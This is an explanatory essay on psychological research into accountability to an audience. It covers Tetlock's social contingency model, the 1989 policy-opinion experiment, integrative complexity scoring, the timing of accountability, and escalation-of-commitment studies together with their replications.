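# Accountability to an audience and its effects on biased judgment

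## What is accountability to an audience?

In psychology, accountability is the expectation that one may have to justify one's judgments or actions to another person or group, called the audience. For example, if a manager has to fill a post and then explain her choice to a hiring panel, the panel is her audience.

Suppose she knows the panel wants someone from within the industry, because its members have always hired such people and the chair has told her that they expect to do so again. An insider is then the easiest choice to explain, and she can settle on one without reading the other applications closely. If she has never met the panel and cannot guess what its members want, any choice might draw an objection, so she has a reason to think through the possible objections beforehand.

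The effect of accountability also depends on when the manager learns about the panel. If she hears about it before she opens the first application, her accountability is predecisional, and the knowledge can still change how she reads. If she hears only after she has read everything and picked someone, it is postdecisional. By then she may also have a commitment, meaning a position that she would have to defend or retract. (She could also acquire a commitment while knowing about the panel all along, by announcing her choice early.) Researchers have found three main responses in situations like these: people adopt the position that they know the audience favours (conformity), look for objections before they settle on a view (pre-emptive self-criticism), or think up reasons for a position they have already taken (defensive bolstering).

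The definition depends on what the person expects, so the panel need never meet. Hall, Frink and Buckley explain in *An accountability account* (2015), their review of research in organisations, that accountability in this tradition is a state of mind. A manager is therefore accountable if she wrongly believes that a panel is waiting for her explanation, but not if an auditor will examine her choice without her knowledge. The explanation must also have consequences, though these can be slight. *Shamed If You Do, Shamed If You Do Not*, an article on people's tolerance of civilian casualties in war, lists penalties for a poor justification that range from scornful looks to the loss of one's livelihood, liberty or life. Many researchers separate accountability from responsibility because a person can feel responsible with nobody else involved, whereas accountability requires an outside audience.

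### Where the research came from

Psychologists were already studying accountable negotiators in the early 1970s, but the psychologist Philip Tetlock did much to shape the subject as it is today. In his 1985 essay *Accountability: The Neglected Social Context of Judgment and Choice*, he complained that experimenters studying judgment had people solve problems alone in a laboratory, and so virtually ignored the social and organisational settings in which people make decisions.

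According to Psych Safety's *Accountability*, an online summary of the essay, Tetlock borrowed from the philosopher Imre Lakatos the idea that a research programme rests on a hard core of assumptions, and he proposed two for a new programme. One was that having to answer for one's conduct is a universal problem of social life. The other was that people generally want to keep the approval and respect of those they answer to. He pictured the decision-maker as a politician who has to defend positions to constituents. He meant this picture to complement, not replace, the older one of an individual processing information. The essay reported no new experiments. Tetlock drew on published studies, including some of his own, and on case histories of policy decisions.

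The field stayed small for quite a while. For a 1998 review, Dwight Frink and Richard Klimoski searched the management and psychology literature and found fewer than 50 references to accountability, about half of them by five researchers and their colleagues. Much of the early evidence therefore reflects the habits of a few laboratories. Hall and colleagues later found 234 articles on the accountability and responsibility of individuals.

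### Four components

In 1999 Jennifer Lerner and Tetlock reviewed the psychological experiments and pointed out that an experimenter who makes people accountable usually changes several things at once. They distinguished four components. The first is the mere presence of another person, as when a colleague sits in the room while the hiring manager reads. The second is identifiability, as when her name goes on the file and others can link the choice to her. The third is the expectation of evaluation, as when she knows the panel will rate her choice. Lerner and Tetlock described this evaluation as assessment under "normative ground rules" and with "implied consequences" (quoted in TheorizeIt, a wiki on theories of information systems). The fourth is reason-giving, as when she must tell the panel why she chose as she did.

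Any of these can occur without the others. A shop assistant under a security camera is identifiable but may never have to explain anything. A person in a confessional gives an account of himself without giving his name. Experimenters have used the word "accountability" for different combinations of these elements. In the public condition of *Accountability Accentuates Interindividual-Intergroup Discontinuity by Enforcing Parochialism*, a study of competition between groups, others could see participants' choices but not their stated reasons, so participants did not have to explain themselves to the onlookers.

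If an experimenter finds a difference between a confidential group and a fully accountable one, any of the four components could have produced it. Sedikides, Herbst and colleagues (2002) faced this problem and then addressed it in *Accountability as a Deterrent to Self-Enhancement*, a study of the tendency to rate oneself too favourably. In their first experiment, 77 students wrote a one-page essay on whether the United States should explore Mars and then graded their own work. Some expected to defend their grades in a ten-minute conversation with a graduate student who had won writing awards, while the others believed their grades were confidential. On a nine-step scale, the accountable students gave themselves 6.31 on average and the unaccountable students 6.82.

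The accountable students may have been more modest because they had to give reasons, or because they had put their first names on every page while the others had used a made-up number. To separate these explanations, Sedikides and colleagues later tested 150 students in three groups, this time with an eleven-step scale. Students who had to justify their grades under their own names averaged 7.21. Those who had to justify them in writing, but anonymously, averaged 7.94, which did not differ reliably from the 8.27 of students who had nothing to justify. Most of the effect seems to have come from being identifiable, and having to give reasons added little without it.

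The separation was imperfect, because only 28 of 49 students in the anonymous group believed that they would have to explain their grades, compared with 40 of 45 in the named group. Some of the anonymous students may therefore have graded generously because they did not feel accountable at all. The difference between the groups remained after a statistical correction for this belief. An organisation that wants more modest self-assessments might get them by asking people to sign their names, without setting up a hearing.

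### What makes a judgment biased

A cognitive bias is a systematic error in judgment, meaning that people tend to err in the same direction, so their errors do not cancel out over many cases. To call a judgment biased, a researcher therefore needs a standard to compare it with, and that standard differs from one bias to another.

*Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability* (Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger, 1989) discusses three biases that experimenters had studied in accountable people. One is the primacy effect, the extra weight that people give to whatever they learn first. The standard for this bias is consistency, because the same evidence should lead to the same verdict in any order. A researcher can therefore detect it by shuffling the order, without knowing which verdict is right. Another is overconfidence, which is judged against the facts. Someone who claims to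 be 90 per cent sure of each of a hundred answers should have about ninety of them right.

Overattribution is the habit of attributing what people do to their character or beliefs while neglecting the pressures on them. For example, a reader might treat an essay as the writer's sincere opinion even though a teacher assigned the position. The standard for a correct judgment is less precise in this case, because the reader should discount the essay as evidence of the writer's opinion, but it is hard to say exactly how much.

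Sedikides and colleagues had students grade their own essays and found that students who were identifiable gave themselves lower grades than students who were not. They compared the groups with one another, not with an independent grader's marks, so they measured relative self-enhancement. This comparison can't show whether the lower grades were more accurate, because a modest student may grade a good essay too low.

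Researchers therefore do not assume that a change in judgment under accountability is an improvement. Lerner and Tetlock (2003) organised their later review, *Bridging Individual, Interpersonal, and Institutional Approaches to Judgment and Decision Making*, around the conditions under which accountability reduces a bias, has no effect on it or makes it worse.

### The standard experiment

For example, in their 1989 study, Tetlock and colleagues randomly assigned 325 participants to conditions and asked them about four policy issues of the day: affirmative action quotas, tuition fees at the University of California, a freeze on nuclear weapons, and capital punishment.

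The experimenters promised the control group confidentiality. To make the promise believable, they told participants that nobody could trace the answers to them, that researchers at another institution would do the analysis, and that they should write a five-digit number of their choice on the pages instead of their names. The accountable groups received the same instructions but also learned that, later in the session, they would have to explain and justify their opinions to another participant in an audiotaped discussion. Some of them learned that this partner was consistently liberal or consistently conservative, while others learned nothing about the partner's views.

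Participants then had five minutes to write down their thoughts and feelings about each issue. Next, they judged each policy on three seven-point scales (unfair to fair, foolish to wise, bad to good). Accountable participants knew that the partner would see these ratings, and they signed their names. The experimenters reversed the order for half of the participants, who took a stand before listing their thoughts. This makes it possible to study commitment.

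The partner was going to see the ratings, so a participant who wanted to please the partner had a motive to adjust them. The thoughts participants listed were confidential, even in the accountable groups. If those thoughts change when people expect to justify themselves, accountability probably affects more than what they are willing to say in public. The thoughts may still not be a pure record of private belief, since a person who expects a debate in a few minutes may use the time to rehearse for it.

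The method has two weaknesses. The accountable participants expected a listener, a record, their name on the page and a demand for reasons all at once, so the comparison cannot show which of these caused the effect. Also, a control group may not feel as unaccountable as the experimenter intends. *Testing Education and Accountability as Moderators of the Self-Interest Bias*, a more recent study of moral judgment, asked participants whether they expected to explain their judgments to an experimenter, on a seven-point scale where 4 meant "I am not sure". The accountable group averaged 5.50, but the control group averaged 4.61, which is also on the "yes" side of the midpoint. When the two groups feel this similar, an experiment is likely to understate the effect of accountability.

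### Integrative complexity

Researchers can measure how people think about capital punishment, even though there is no agreed right answer to check their opinions against. The usual measure is integrative complexity, a score from 1 to 7 that trained coders give to a piece of text. Harold Schroder and two colleagues published the original scoring system in 1967 to measure differences in people's style of thinking. Later researchers found that the scores also vary with the situation a person is in.

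Coders look for two things. Differentiation is the number of distinct considerations that the writer recognises. Integration is the extent to which the writer connects them, and it requires differentiation first, because a single consideration has nothing to connect with. Tetlock and colleagues printed answers on capital punishment from their own participants to show the levels:

- **Score 1.** The writer calls the death penalty barbaric, holds that civilised societies do not kill in revenge however terrible the crime, and cannot see why other people find this difficult. There is one consideration and no other side.
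- **Score 3.** The writer is torn. Some crimes are so vile that they seem to demand death, but courts make mistakes and might execute an innocent person. Two considerations stand side by side, and nothing relates them.
- **Score 5.** The writer explains the disagreement by point of view: victims want revenge and criminals want leniency, which circumstances may sometimes justify. The writer ends up supporting the death penalty, but only where guilt is certain and the crime especially vicious. The considerations now work together, as conditions on a conclusion.

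Even-numbered scores mark the transitions between levels. A score of 7 requires describing complex trade-offs between values, and nobody in the study earned one. Scores were low throughout, with averages from 1.32 to 2.05 across the eight experimental conditions. So when researchers in this field report "more complex" thinking, they usually mean that people acknowledged another side somewhat more often.

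Two coders scored the texts, and their scores agreed well (a correlation of .87). One coder knew neither the hypotheses nor the conditions, and that coder's score settled any disagreement. The researchers also computed a simpler index of one-sidedness. They counted each participant's liberal, conservative and neutral thoughts on an issue, then divided the larger of the liberal and conservative counts by the total. A participant with four liberal thoughts and one conservative thought gets 4/5, or 0.8, and one whose thoughts are all liberal or all conservative gets 1. The index had a strong negative correlation with the coders' scores (−.80).

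For both measures, coders score the structure of an answer and ignore whether it is correct and which position it supports. In principle, an opponent and a supporter of the death penalty can earn the same score. Someone who carefully balances two false beliefs against each other scores higher than someone who gives a single decisive reason for a true conclusion (a score of 1).

The surrounding climate of opinion can also matter. Participants in the 1989 study listed 2.7 times as many liberal thoughts as conservative ones, but complexity correlated more strongly with the number of conservative thoughts (.34) than with the number of liberal thoughts (.07). Tetlock and colleagues attributed this to the mostly liberal sample, in which a conservative thought often qualified an otherwise liberal answer.

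## How do people think when they must justify a view?

By the mid-1980s psychologists had plenty of evidence that accountability affects judgment, but their results seemed contradictory. Negotiators who expected to justify a deal to the people they represented found it harder to compromise, apparently because they wanted to look tough. In other experiments, people who had to justify their judgments considered more of the evidence and made smaller systematic errors. In still others, they concentrated on arguing that they had been right all along. In their 1989 paper, Tetlock and colleagues asked when each response occurs. Their experiment tested the social contingency model, an answer Tetlock had proposed in a 1985 essay.

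### The social contingency model

Tetlock assumed that people are "cognitive misers" who like to make up their minds quickly, easily and with confidence. They also want the approval of whoever they answer to. So they look for the easiest way to reach a position that the audience will accept, which depends on what they know about the audience and whether they have already taken a stand.

If the hiring manager knows what the panel wants and hasn't yet taken a position, her easiest option is to adopt the panel's preference. Tetlock called this rule of thumb the acceptability heuristic, and it produces conformity.

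If she doesn't know what the panel wants, she can't use the shortcut and turns to pre-emptive self-criticism instead. She still wants the panel's approval, but now she has to think harder to get it.

If she has already told colleagues which candidate she prefers, adopting the panel's view would make her look unwilling to stand by her convictions, and dwelling on her candidate's weaknesses would make the choice harder to defend. Tetlock therefore expected her to engage in defensive bolstering, spending most of her effort on reasons why she was right, whether or not she knew the panel's views.

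Conformity and defensive bolstering can look alike to an audience. If a panel prefers an internal candidate and the manager makes a one-sided case for that person, the panel can't tell whether she adopted its preference or made up her mind weeks ago. The two are easier to distinguish when the panel disagrees with her, because a manager who conforms moves towards the panel's view, while one who bolsters keeps and defends her own.

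Tetlock and colleagues left open the possibility that people use more than one strategy at a time. Someone facing an audience whose views she doesn't know might guess its position, move towards it and also prepare for objections, which would leave her with a complex view somewhere in the middle. Someone who knows the audience's views might adopt them in public and also accept part of them privately.

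One practical implication is that leaders who want careful advice should keep their own opinions to themselves until they have heard it. According to Psych Safety, Tetlock thought Alexander George's "multiple advocacy" was a proposal of this kind particularly worth investigating. In multiple advocacy, advocates from different parts of an organisation hold a structured, balanced debate. George considered it crucial that the participants not know what the top leadership thinks.

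### The 1983 study

Tetlock had already found two of the three responses in his 1983 paper, *Accountability and Complexity of Thought*. Participants who expected to justify their views to someone they knew to be liberal or conservative shifted their stated positions towards that person's, but their thinking became no more complex. According to Psych Safety, those who didn't know the other person's views did not shift their positions, but they thought in more complex ways and seemed to anticipate counterarguments.

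Tetlock and colleagues later recalled that, among people in the 1983 study who knew their audience's views, those who resisted shifting towards those views thought in more complex ways than those who shifted. This fits the idea that disagreeing with an audience takes more effort than agreeing with it.

The study came two years before the essay that set out the model, and the essay drew on it, so the study probably helped to shape the model as well as test it. The 1989 experiment was a stricter test because the researchers derived predictions about all three responses from a model already in print.

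### Complexity before and after taking a stand

The 1989 experiment had eight groups of about forty people, one for each combination of audience (none, unknown, liberal or conservative) and task order (thoughts first or ratings first).

Every accountable participant learned about the coming conversation before doing either task, so those who gave their ratings first committed themselves knowing they would have to justify their position. The experiment therefore tests commitment. Studying people who learn too late that they are accountable requires a different kind of experiment.

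The table shows the average integrative complexity of the listed thoughts, on the scale from 1 to 7.

| When participants listed their thoughts | Not accountable | Unknown audience | Liberal audience | Conservative audience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before rating the policies | 1.56 | 2.05 | 1.66 | 1.76 |
| After rating the policies | 1.64 | 1.39 | 1.32 | 1.47 |

Among people who listed their thoughts first, only those with an unknown audience thought in clearly more complex ways than the control group. Their average complexity score of 2.05 was reliably higher than every other group's in the experiment. The pattern held for three of the four issues when analyzed separately. The results for the fourth, tuition fees, were in the same direction but not significant.

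For people who had already rated the policies, accountability had the opposite effect, lowering the complexity of their thinking whatever the audience. The evidence for this drop was weakest for the conservative audience. The researchers reported a p-value of .05 for that comparison, but their test statistic gives that value only in a one-sided test, which ignores the possibility of a rise. An ordinary two-sided test would give about .10.

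The clearest evidence comes from the two groups with an unknown audience, who expected the same conversation with the same kind of stranger. Compared with the matching control group, this expectation raised complexity by about half a point in people who had not yet taken a stand and lowered it by a quarter of a point in people who had.

People who had already committed themselves by rating the policies listed more liberal thoughts than people who listed their thoughts first (2.16 per issue, against 1.72), as one would expect from a mostly liberal sample defending its opinions. Liberal thoughts also correlated more strongly with liberal ratings when people gave their ratings first (.74) than when they listed their thoughts first (.60).

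The index of one-sidedness mostly matched the complexity scores, except among people who listed their thoughts first for a conservative audience. They scored 0.74, about as balanced as those with an unknown audience (0.75) and more balanced than the control group (0.82). This may have little to do with self-criticism. If people in a mostly liberal group start thinking about what a conservative would say, they add conservative thoughts to their lists, which makes the lists more balanced. A liberal's thoughts can therefore look even-handed while she is shifting towards the conservative audience's view.

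### Moving towards the audience

The researchers measured conformity by averaging the ratings across the four issues, again on a scale from 1 to 7, where a higher number meant a more liberal attitude. Among participants who listed their thoughts first, the control group averaged 4.80, those who expected a liberal partner averaged about 5.5, and those who expected a conservative partner averaged about 4.4.

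Participants moved further towards the liberal than towards the conservative. Tetlock and colleagues attributed this to the political mood among the participants, which probably made them less willing to move right.

An unknown audience moved the average rating only 0.12 points closer to the midpoint, to 4.68. The researchers had worried that people with an unknown audience might avoid sharp disagreement by marking the middle of every scale without thinking much. The small shift suggests that they rarely did this, and marking the middle would not explain why their private thoughts became more complex.

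The other half of the participants gave their ratings before listing any thoughts, and conformity largely disappeared. The average ratings were 4.64 for the control group, 4.50 for an unknown audience, 4.71 for a liberal one and 4.67 for a conservative one. These differences could easily be due to chance.

### Where the model went wrong

This absence of conformity is a problem for the model. Participants who rated the policies first knew what their partner thought, had not yet committed themselves, and knew that the partner would see their ratings. According to the model, people in this position use the acceptability heuristic, but these participants didn't.

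Tetlock and colleagues recognized that calling agreement with an audience a heuristic might be misleading. If people agree almost automatically, they should do so whether or not they have had time to think. But people might also agree because they prepare for the conversation by imagining how the other person sees the issue, which makes that person's arguments more prominent in their minds. In that case, their views should shift only after they have had time to prepare, and this is what happened. The researchers concluded that the shifts came largely from efforts to understand the partner's political perspective.

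The people who conformed in this experiment seem to have thought mainly about one side of the issue, which would explain why their complexity scores stayed close to the control group's. Contrary to the model's assumption, they were not avoiding thought. A person can work hard to see an issue as a liberal would without considering what a conservative would object to.

Conformity may not always take this much work. The participants had to imagine a stranger's reasons on four issues, including university tuition fees, from only a short description of the stranger. An employee who has worked for the same boss for ten years may need no such preparation. In an interview with Beck (2017), Tetlock said that people move towards what they take to be the social centre of gravity, sometimes unconsciously and sometimes deliberately.

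The model also wrongly predicted that people would simplify their thoughts after taking any stand, even an anonymous one, because they want to see themselves as consistent. The researchers expected accountability to strengthen this tendency by adding the wish to look consistent to others. But in the unaccountable groups, complexity did not drop after people took a stand. It was 1.56 before and 1.64 after. (The paper's text attaches these two numbers to the wrong groups, but the difference between them is too small to matter.) Thought became simpler only when people had both taken a position and expected to answer for it.

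This result may depend on the kind of commitment involved. Circling numbers on an anonymous form requires no sacrifice, and nobody can later hold the person to it. Someone who has privately spent a year or a large sum on a project has much more reason to persuade herself that it was worthwhile. Even in this experiment, unaccountable people who had already taken a stand listed more liberal thoughts than those who had not (2.26 against 1.75). Their thinking may have shifted towards their position without becoming less complex.

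Tetlock and colleagues offered two explanations for why bolstering occurred only with an audience. Expecting a conversation may make people more self-aware and therefore more bothered by contradictions in their thinking. Or they may be preparing arguments to make their position look sound. The researchers regarded the explanations as complementary, and the experiment can't distinguish between them.

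Personality explained less than the researchers had hoped. Participants filled in a questionnaire on dogmatism, the tendency to think in rigid, black-and-white terms. More dogmatic participants had somewhat lower complexity scores overall (a correlation of −.21), but they were no more prone to bolstering and no less prone to self-criticism than the others.

Social anxiety was a better predictor of how complexly people thought. According to the paper, anxious people thought in more complex ways when they faced an unknown audience and had no position to defend, and in simpler ways when they had to defend a position to a conservative. I would not put much weight on this pattern because it comes from two groups of about forty people each.

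The paper also describes the two correlations as running in opposite directions but prints both with a minus sign, so at least one contains an error.

Accountable participants were more nervous than unaccountable ones (4.30 against 3.11 on a seven-point scale), more embarrassed and more uncomfortable, though they also reported having more fun. They felt this way regardless of the audience or the order of the tasks, so nerves alone can't explain why accountability made thinking more complex in one group and simpler in others. Tetlock and colleagues made the same argument about self-awareness, which the tape recorder could have heightened, since every accountable participant expected to be recorded.

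### Do people change their minds or only their words?

If a liberal rates the death penalty more favourably when she expects to meet a conservative, she may have come to see some merit in it, or she may just be being polite.

The confidential thought lists are better evidence on this point than the ratings, because politeness towards the partner does not easily explain a change in notes that the partner would never read. Among people who listed their thoughts first, those expecting a liberal partner wrote an average of 2.00 liberal and 0.49 conservative thoughts per issue. Those expecting a conservative partner wrote 1.49 liberal and 0.93 conservative thoughts, and the control group fell in between on both measures.

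Tetlock and colleagues also used an analysis of covariance to test how much of the shift in ratings was associated with the shift in thoughts. This method estimates how much the groups' ratings would still differ if everyone had listed the same numbers of liberal and conservative thoughts. The adjustment should make little difference if people had only tailored their words, but it should eliminate the differences between the groups if their thoughts accounted for the whole shift.

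The adjustment substantially reduced the shifts towards both audiences, but both remained statistically significant. It also removed the reliable difference between the two task orders. This supports the explanation that people conformed only after thinking because the thinking itself changed their views.

The simplest interpretation is that people partly changed what they thought and partly changed what they said, but the proportions are uncertain. Counting thoughts is a crude measure because a passing remark counts as much as the argument that decided the matter, so some of the shift that remained after adjusting for the counts may reflect thinking they missed. The counts could also overstate the role of thinking, since a participant might first decide to please her partner and then write down thoughts to match.

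Another way to tell whether people have really changed their minds is to see whether they keep their new views once the audience has gone. Tetlock described to Beck what he calls "elastic-band shifts", in which people adopt the audience's view and return to their own when the audience disappears. The 1989 experiment can't show whether this happened, because participants rated the policies only once, while they still expected the conversation.

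Similarly, pre-emptive self-criticism may mean that a person is reconsidering her view or that she is preparing replies to objections. The ratings of people with an unknown audience barely moved on average, so their more complex thoughts may not have led many of them to a different conclusion.

### How large and how reliable is the effect?

If every answer had scored either 1 (a single consideration) or 3 (two considerations side by side), an average complexity score of 2.05 would mean that about half of the answers acknowledged another side, compared with a little over a quarter in the control group. That is a sizeable improvement in how often people noticed a competing consideration, but it falls far short of weighing values against each other and specifying when each should prevail.

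Later researchers have not always found the improvement. In an undergraduate thesis, *The Effect of Accountability on Dialectical and Elaborative Complexity*, Ploger (2018) asked 185 students for their views on abortion, immigration, climate change and gun ownership. Some expected to explain their views to someone whose opinions they did not know, while the others were promised anonymity. The accountable students' answers were not reliably more complex (p = .324).

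The study also tested whether accountability shifts the kind of complexity from elaborating a single view toward acknowledging opposing views. It found no evidence of that either.

Ploger did find that accountable students were more likely to drop out (p = .007). This makes the comparison harder to interpret, because the students who stayed may have differed from those who left. If students with mixed feelings preferred to leave, the accountable group would have kept more students with simple, firm opinions, and the averages could have hidden a real effect on thinking. There may also have been no effect. Either way, the drop-outs suggest that some people avoid having to justify themselves by not giving an opinion at all, a response the social contingency model leaves out. This may be harder to do in a laboratory session than in a meeting, where employees can stay quiet.

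*The social context of accountability*, a thesis from Virginia Tech, tested the model on performance appraisals by raters who expected a supervisor to review their work. Raters who knew the supervisor's view moved their scores towards it. The model also predicted that raters would think in more complex ways when they did not know the supervisor's view, but the thesis did not find this.

Conformity to a known audience appeared in both of Tetlock's experiments and again in the appraisal study. Pre-emptive self-criticism appeared in Tetlock's experiments but in neither thesis. Two student theses aren't enough to overturn the earlier experiments, and appraising an employee is a different task from thinking about nuclear weapons. An organisation that conceals its leaders' views can probably expect less conformity, but it can be less confident that people will think more carefully.

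### Complex thinking and accurate thinking

None of these results shows that people reached better conclusions, since the four policy issues had no agreed right answers.

When a task has right answers, having to justify a view sometimes makes people's thinking both more complex and more accurate. In *Accountability and Judgment Processes in a Personality Prediction Task*, Tetlock and Kim (1987) showed participants real test-takers' answers to 16 items from a personality questionnaire and asked them to make predictions about those people. Participants who knew from the start that they would have to justify their predictions thought in more complex ways and predicted more accurately.

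*The role of complex thought in clinical prediction* (2000) tested 112 people on clinical predictions, a task in which people are often much too confident. Accountability made their confidence more appropriate under some conditions, but it was unrelated to their accuracy. They may have gained a better sense of how little they knew without learning anything that would improve their predictions.

More complex thinking helps when the additional considerations are relevant, as when a juror remembers evidence for the other side, but it can make a judgment worse when they are not. A person who conscientiously takes everything into account will then give weight to facts she should have ignored. According to a review published by the National Academies, one perverse effect of accountability is that it can make people more easily distracted by information with little predictive value.

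## What changes once a person is committed?

A person who learns that she must justify a decision only after making it usually has two problems. She read the evidence without expecting to explain herself, and she now has a position to defend. Either problem can occur without the other. A hiring manager who learns about the panel after reading every application, but before settling on anyone, has had late notice but isn't committed. If she knew about the panel from the start but announced a favourite on the first morning, she is committed despite the early notice.

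The 1989 experiment on policy opinions varied commitment but gave every accountable participant early notice, so it could not show the effect of late notice. In three experiments during the 1980s, Tetlock gave people the same evidence and varied when they learned that they would have to justify their judgment.

### Learning too late

*Accountability and the Perseverance of First Impressions* (1983) describes an experiment by Tetlock, separate from the one on political opinions that he published the same year. Participants read conflicting evidence about a murder defendant and judged his guilt. Tetlock varied whether they read the evidence against the defendant or the evidence in his favour first. Some participants learned before reading that they would have to justify their judgment, some learned only after reading, and some never expected to justify it.

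People who did not expect to justify themselves showed a primacy effect, meaning that their verdicts depended on which facts they had seen first. According to Psych Safety, accountability helped only if people knew about it before they saw the evidence. Tetlock and Boettger (1989) later reported that with early notice, the primacy effect disappeared and people remembered the evidence better. The improvement in memory suggests that they had read the file differently, because merely being more cautious about their verdicts would have given them no reason to remember more.

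In Tetlock's *Accountability: A Social Check on the Fundamental Attribution Error* (1985), participants read an essay whose writer had been told which side to argue, then judged what he really believed. Readers who knew in advance that they would have to justify their impressions took more account of the fact that he had been assigned his position. Those who found out only after reading the essay made the usual mistake of attributing it too much to his own beliefs, as did readers who were not accountable at all.

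In their personality prediction task, Tetlock and Kim also varied when people learned that they were accountable. Those who learned only after seeing the test-takers' answers did not show the gains in complexity and accuracy that came with early notice. This result matters because the researchers could check the predictions against the test-takers' actual answers, whereas an invented murder case has no known correct verdict.

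In all three experiments, people who learned late that they would be accountable had read the evidence but had not yet given their judgment. They still had time to reconsider without contradicting a position they had already stated.

### Why a second look doesn't help

The usual explanation is that the first impression has already affected how people encoded the evidence (interpreted it and stored it in memory). Suppose the murder file includes a neighbour who heard the defendant shouting at the victim a week before the death. A reader who already suspects the defendant takes the shouting as a sign of motive, while one who thinks he is innocent takes it as an ordinary quarrel and may soon forget it. If they learn only after finishing the file that they must justify their verdicts, both can think hard, but they will be relying on the evidence as they interpreted and remembered it.

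Impressions can be hard to undo. People who receive false feedback about their ability at a task go on partly believing it even after the experimenter tells them it was made up. Kruglanski and Freund (1983), in *The freezing and un-freezing of lay inferences*, described a related process called "epistemic freezing", in which a person becomes less aware of plausible alternatives to her judgment and of evidence that doesn't fit it. They expected time pressure to increase freezing and fear of a bad evaluation to reduce it. On this view, early notice of accountability works by keeping people from freezing while they read.

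Another possible explanation for the failure of late notice is that people privately make up their minds while reading and, once they learn they are accountable, defend that conclusion. This would be defensive bolstering without any public commitment. If it were the main reason, people with late notice should have done worse than people who were never accountable, because only they had a reason to build a defence. In the essay experiment the two groups did about equally badly, as one would expect if the damage occurred during reading. A small amount of bolstering could still have gone undetected.

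Tetlock suspected that postdecisional accountability makes many biases worse. The experiments on late notice support only the weaker claim that it doesn't reduce them.

The encoding explanation is also limited to cases where people form an impression early and hold on to it, which they don't always do. In some other mock trials, the evidence people read last has had the most influence. To test the explanation directly, researchers could give people late notice and then let them reread the whole file. If encoding is the problem, the second reading should recover at least part of the benefit of early notice. People who are defending a conclusion may instead reread the file for evidence that supports it.

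### Justifying a decision that has gone wrong

The evidence that people become more biased when they defend themselves comes largely from research on escalation of commitment, which means continuing to put money, time or effort into a course of action after learning that it is going badly. Staw (1981) gave the example of someone who has spent three years on an advanced degree with poor job prospects and carries on with it rather than switching to a new field. Brockner (1992) gave a national example, the United States in Vietnam.

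The best-known experiment is from Staw's *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (1976). He asked 240 business students to make financial decisions for an imaginary company that had $10 million to invest in either its consumer division or its industrial division. Some students made this choice themselves, while others were told that another financial officer had made it. The students then saw figures for the next five years. For some, the chosen division had recovered and the other had declined, and for the rest it was the reverse. Finally, the students divided another $20 million between the two divisions.

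Staw measured how much of the new money went to the division that had received the earlier investment. Students gave it more if they had chosen it themselves, and more if it had done badly. The two factors also interacted, and students who were responsible for a failing investment put in the most. Staw explained this as self-justification. Investing more in a failing project offers a chance to prove that the original decision was sound, whereas pulling out means admitting that it wasn't. He warned of a vicious circle in which the extra money leads to further losses, and so to a greater need for justification.

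Staw varied commitment by varying who had made the earlier choice, but he did not compare people who had an audience with people who had none. In *The Trapped Administrator* (1979), Frederick Fox and Staw had business students play administrators responsible for a policy that was going badly. They varied how secure the administrators' jobs were and how strongly the board, their audience, resisted the policy. Administrators with insecure jobs and a sceptical board were the most likely to put more resources into the failing policy.

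This result illustrates the difference between conformity and defensive bolstering. An administrator who only wanted to please the board could have cut funding for the policy, which she knew the board disliked. Insecure administrators did the opposite, even though they had the most to lose from displeasing the board. Cutting the funding would have meant admitting that they had been wrong to pursue the policy and that the board had been right about it. In terms of the social contingency model, the administrators knew their audience's views, but their commitment stopped them from adopting those views.

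Tetlock and colleagues cited the experiment as evidence that accountability makes it harder to write off money already spent and to admit a mistake. I would describe the finding a little more narrowly, because the experimenters varied how threatening the situation was for someone with a policy to defend. Administrators with a secure job and a supportive board still had to answer to that board, so the experiment is better evidence about which audiences provoke bolstering than about what happens without an audience.

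### Does escalation replicate?

In *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment*, Dhanda, Ziano and colleagues (2025) repeated Staw's 1976 experiment online with 400 people, using the same kind of case and the same financial figures. The table shows how many millions of the new 20 million dollars participants gave, on average, to the division chosen earlier.

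| Who made the earlier choice | The chosen division did well | The chosen division did badly |
|---|---|---|
| The participant | 11.49 | 8.41 |
| Another financial officer | 9.02 | 6.99 |

The effect of personal responsibility was only slightly smaller than in the original (0.41 standard deviations against 0.49), with participants giving more money to a division they had chosen themselves. But the effect of bad results was reversed, and participants gave more money to divisions that were doing well. Those who had chosen the failing division were slower than others to move money away from it, but even they gave it less than half of the new money.

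The replication also raises doubts about the explanation. If people give money to their earlier choice to justify it, having made the choice should matter most when it has turned out badly, since a successful choice needs no defence. Staw had found a statistically reliable difference in this direction. In the replication, people who had made the choice themselves gave 1.42 million dollars more than those who had not when the division did badly, and 2.47 million more when it did well. The difference between these two increases was not statistically reliable, but it does not support the idea that failure creates a special need for justification.

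A simpler explanation is that people who choose a division tend to like it. The participants who made the first choice had presumably picked the division that looked better to them, and they may have still believed in it when they saw the new figures. Those who inherited somebody else's choice had no such preference on average. The two groups may therefore have differed in whether they agreed with the choice, as well as in whether they were responsible for it. In research published in 2009, Stefan Schulz-Hardt and colleagues identified preference for the original option as a factor in escalation.

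Other replications have also failed or had mixed results. FORRT's *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, an entry in an online record of replication attempts, lists one from 2021 in which 365 participants showed no escalation and invested more in the more promising projects, and another from 2022 with mixed results. Dhanda and colleagues also tested a different scenario, in which a person has bet a friend that a bus will arrive soon and must decide whether to continue the bet. With 568 participants, they failed to reproduce an earlier finding that personal responsibility increases escalation.

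Staw's vicious circle has weak support too. McCain (1986) pointed out that the main evidence for self-justification was that committed people invest more than uncommitted people, and that this difference showed little sign of lasting over repeated investments. People may keep investing after the first bad news and then stop after the second or third.

None of these replications put participants in front of a hostile board, so they don't directly contradict Fox and Staw. But they weaken the case that people escalate merely because they were responsible for the original choice. If escalation is common in organisations, the fear of losing face or a job may explain more of it than the early research suggested. Simonson and Staw found in 1992 that asking people to answer for how they decide reduced escalation, but FORRT's *Deescalation strategies* lists a failed replication, so this remedy is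 also in doubt.

### Image, inner conflict or encoding?

People may stick to a position because they want to look competent to others, because they are uncomfortable admitting a mistake even to themselves, or because they have come to see the evidence as supporting it. Psychologists usually describe the discomfort as cognitive dissonance, a tension between beliefs such as "I am a sensible investor" and "I have wasted ten million dollars".

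The explanations are hard to separate because they often predict the same behaviour. A manager may keep recommending a poor candidate because she worries about her reputation, because she can't bear to have been wrong, or because she misread the applications.

Fox and Staw provide some of the best evidence that image matters. The administrators in their study were all responsible for a policy that was going badly, but their responses varied with the board's attitude and their job security. The board's attitude should have mattered less if the only problem were private discomfort. The study doesn't fully separate image from private discomfort, though, because a threat to one's job might also make it more painful to admit a mistake in private. The 1989 experiment also suggests that image matters, because people who took a stand anonymously did not simplify their thinking afterwards.

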